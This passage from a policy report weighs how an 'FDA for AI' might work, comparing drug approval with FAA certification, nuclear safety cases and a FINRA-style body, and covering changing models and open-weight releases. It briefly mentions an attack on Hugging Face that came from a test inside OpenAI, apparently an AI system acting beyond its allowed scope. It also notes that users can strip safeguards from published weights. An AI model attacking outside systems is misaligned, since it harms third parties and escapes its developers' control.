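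Critics also fear political abuse. Cato Institute (2026) predicts that an approval agency would punish companies the government disliked, a particular danger when the product produces speech. Written criteria and a right of appeal, which the 1938 Act gave drug companies, would reduce that risk. But courts would have more influence over an AI agency than they had over the early FDA. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. If Congress required models to be "safe" without expressly letting the agency define the word, a judge could replace the agency's definition.

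### Models that change or cannot be recalled

A drug's formula stays the same after the FDA approves it, but a developer may alter a chatbot every few weeks. In September 2026 a commission set up by Britain's medicines regulator recommended provisional approval for medical AI, comparing it to the L-plates that learner drivers put on their cars. Manufacturers would have to prove their products were safe in real use before getting full approval, and monitoring would continue afterwards (Mills, 2026, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*).

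The FDA is rethinking its own approach. In August it published a discussion paper on judging medical devices that use generative AI by their competence, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). This idea treats a model more like a trainee doctor than a drug, since a doctor passes general examinations, works under supervision and then treats conditions that no examiner asked about. The FDA has not solved the problem of devices that change, though. One of its questions to the public, as listed by Digital Health Insights, was what to do if a company cannot specify future modifications during testing.

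Open-weight models are harder to regulate this way, because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards. In 1937 inspectors recovered nearly all of the poisonous elixir because each bottle was in one place, but they could not have recovered a file copied to thousands of computers. The regulator would therefore have to apply its strictest test before publication and assume that users would remove every safeguard. This would only work for developers within its jurisdiction, since an American can download a foreign model in minutes, whereas the FDA can stop a suspect drug at the border.

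A rule that applies only at release would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI. Under drug law, a company needs the FDA's permission before it tries a new drug on people, well before it asks to sell it. Many advocates of an "FDA for AI" leave out this earlier requirement. *Certified Safe* includes an equivalent, permission to train, but lists secret use inside companies as one of the main difficulties of enforcement.

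### Aircraft, nuclear plants and stockbrokers

*Certified Safe* prefers the FAA as a model, partly because American airlines had recorded only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication. A collision near Washington killed 67 people the following January, but the record is still impressive. Aircraft certification suits complex machines better than a drug trial does, because engineers test each part against its own requirement and investigate every crash. But it depends on knowing how aircraft fail, and AI evaluators have much less experience to draw on. The FAA has also trusted companies too much. It let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

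The nuclear industry uses safety cases, which are written arguments that a particular plant is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. In a safety case for an AI model, the developer might argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, or that its safeguards are strong enough if it has that knowledge. A safety case does not require a single endpoint, so it can cover a model with many uses. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does, but the regulator needs enough expertise to find any weak step in a long argument written by the company's best engineers.

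A model from financial regulation was gaining support in Washington by the summer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that stockbrokers must join and fund, supervised by a federal agency. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries and change its tests quickly. But FINRA mainly polices how firms treat their customers, whereas an AI version would have to decide how much danger to the public was acceptable while being funded by the companies it regulated.
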